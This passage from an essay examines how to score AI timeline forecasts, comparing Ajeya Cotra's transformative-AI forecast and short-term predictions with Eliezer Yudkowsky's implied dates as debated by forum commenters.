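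TAI arriving before Cotra's median date would be weak evidence that her forecast was wrong, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see half of all such events happen before the median. She gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2052, which implies roughly 25% by 2040. TAI in 2040 would therefore come 12 years before her median without being very surprising under her forecast. Even if an early arrival clearly favoured someone else's forecast, it would not show why hers was late.

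More forecasts would help if they did not share assumptions the way Cotra's and Davidson's medians do. Cotra's short-term predictions are more useful because there are several of them and they can be checked soon. For 2025, she overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark she was asked about, except mainly a set of hard mathematics problems. She badly underestimated the leading AI companies' revenue, predicting about $17 billion when it was $30.5 billion. She does not seem to have consistently expected too little from AI, though she made these predictions four years after the report and had changed her mind about a good deal by then.

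### Cotra against Yudkowsky

One commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* tried to score Cotra against her critic, Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had never published a median, so the commenter inferred one from two remarks. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted about whether a child conceived then would live to see kindergarten, which the commenter took to mean September 2028. Both remarks were partly jokes, but the commenter counted them because ignoring them would give people who joke about dates an advantage over people who write 100-page reports.

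The commenter compared Cotra and Yudkowsky on when AI would arrive that could kill all humans and then run the economy by itself. The commenter guessed that Cotra's median would have been about 2056, while Yudkowsky's was 2028 to 2030. Yudkowsky did better if such AI arrives before 2037, and otherwise Cotra did. The commenter put the chance of arrival by 2037 at about 55%, which left Yudkowsky very slightly ahead.

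The commenter did not explain the choice of 2037, but it holds up surprisingly well, although checking it means turning two jokes into a probability distribution. A hypothetical forecaster in 2020 who gave AI even odds of arriving by 2029, and the same chance each year if it had not already arrived, would have given 2037 itself a probability of about 2%. Cotra's distribution for TAI also gave that year about 2%, but its probabilities were lower than the forecaster's for earlier years and higher for later ones.

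Yudkowsky rejected the comparison. He said that admitting ignorance can be better than saying a lot of wrong things, and that he had replied to Cotra that neither of them knew. Another participant thought he should have stopped there and not also called her timelines too long. Yudkowsky still thought, as he had in his 2021 essay, that people could fairly ask him in which direction she was wrong.

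The first commenter was not satisfied, because Yudkowsky had repeatedly attacked the 2050 date but hardly ever dates that might be too early. The commenter mentioned Anthropic's public prediction of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027 and the scenario *AI 2027*, and thought Cotra would deserve credit for resisting such views if they turned out wrong. Yudkowsky said he had disliked the title *AI 2027* but had expected an objection to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that he would probably have changed it if asked, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have made an error. Yudkowsky also said he had long told people to stop trading timelines as if they were astrological signs.

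His claim not to know is fair, though limited, and nobody can score it. He can't gain much from the claim that Cotra's date was too late, which can be scored, because she already gave TAI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2050. Even if he had been certain that it would arrive by then, its arrival would favour him by only two to one.
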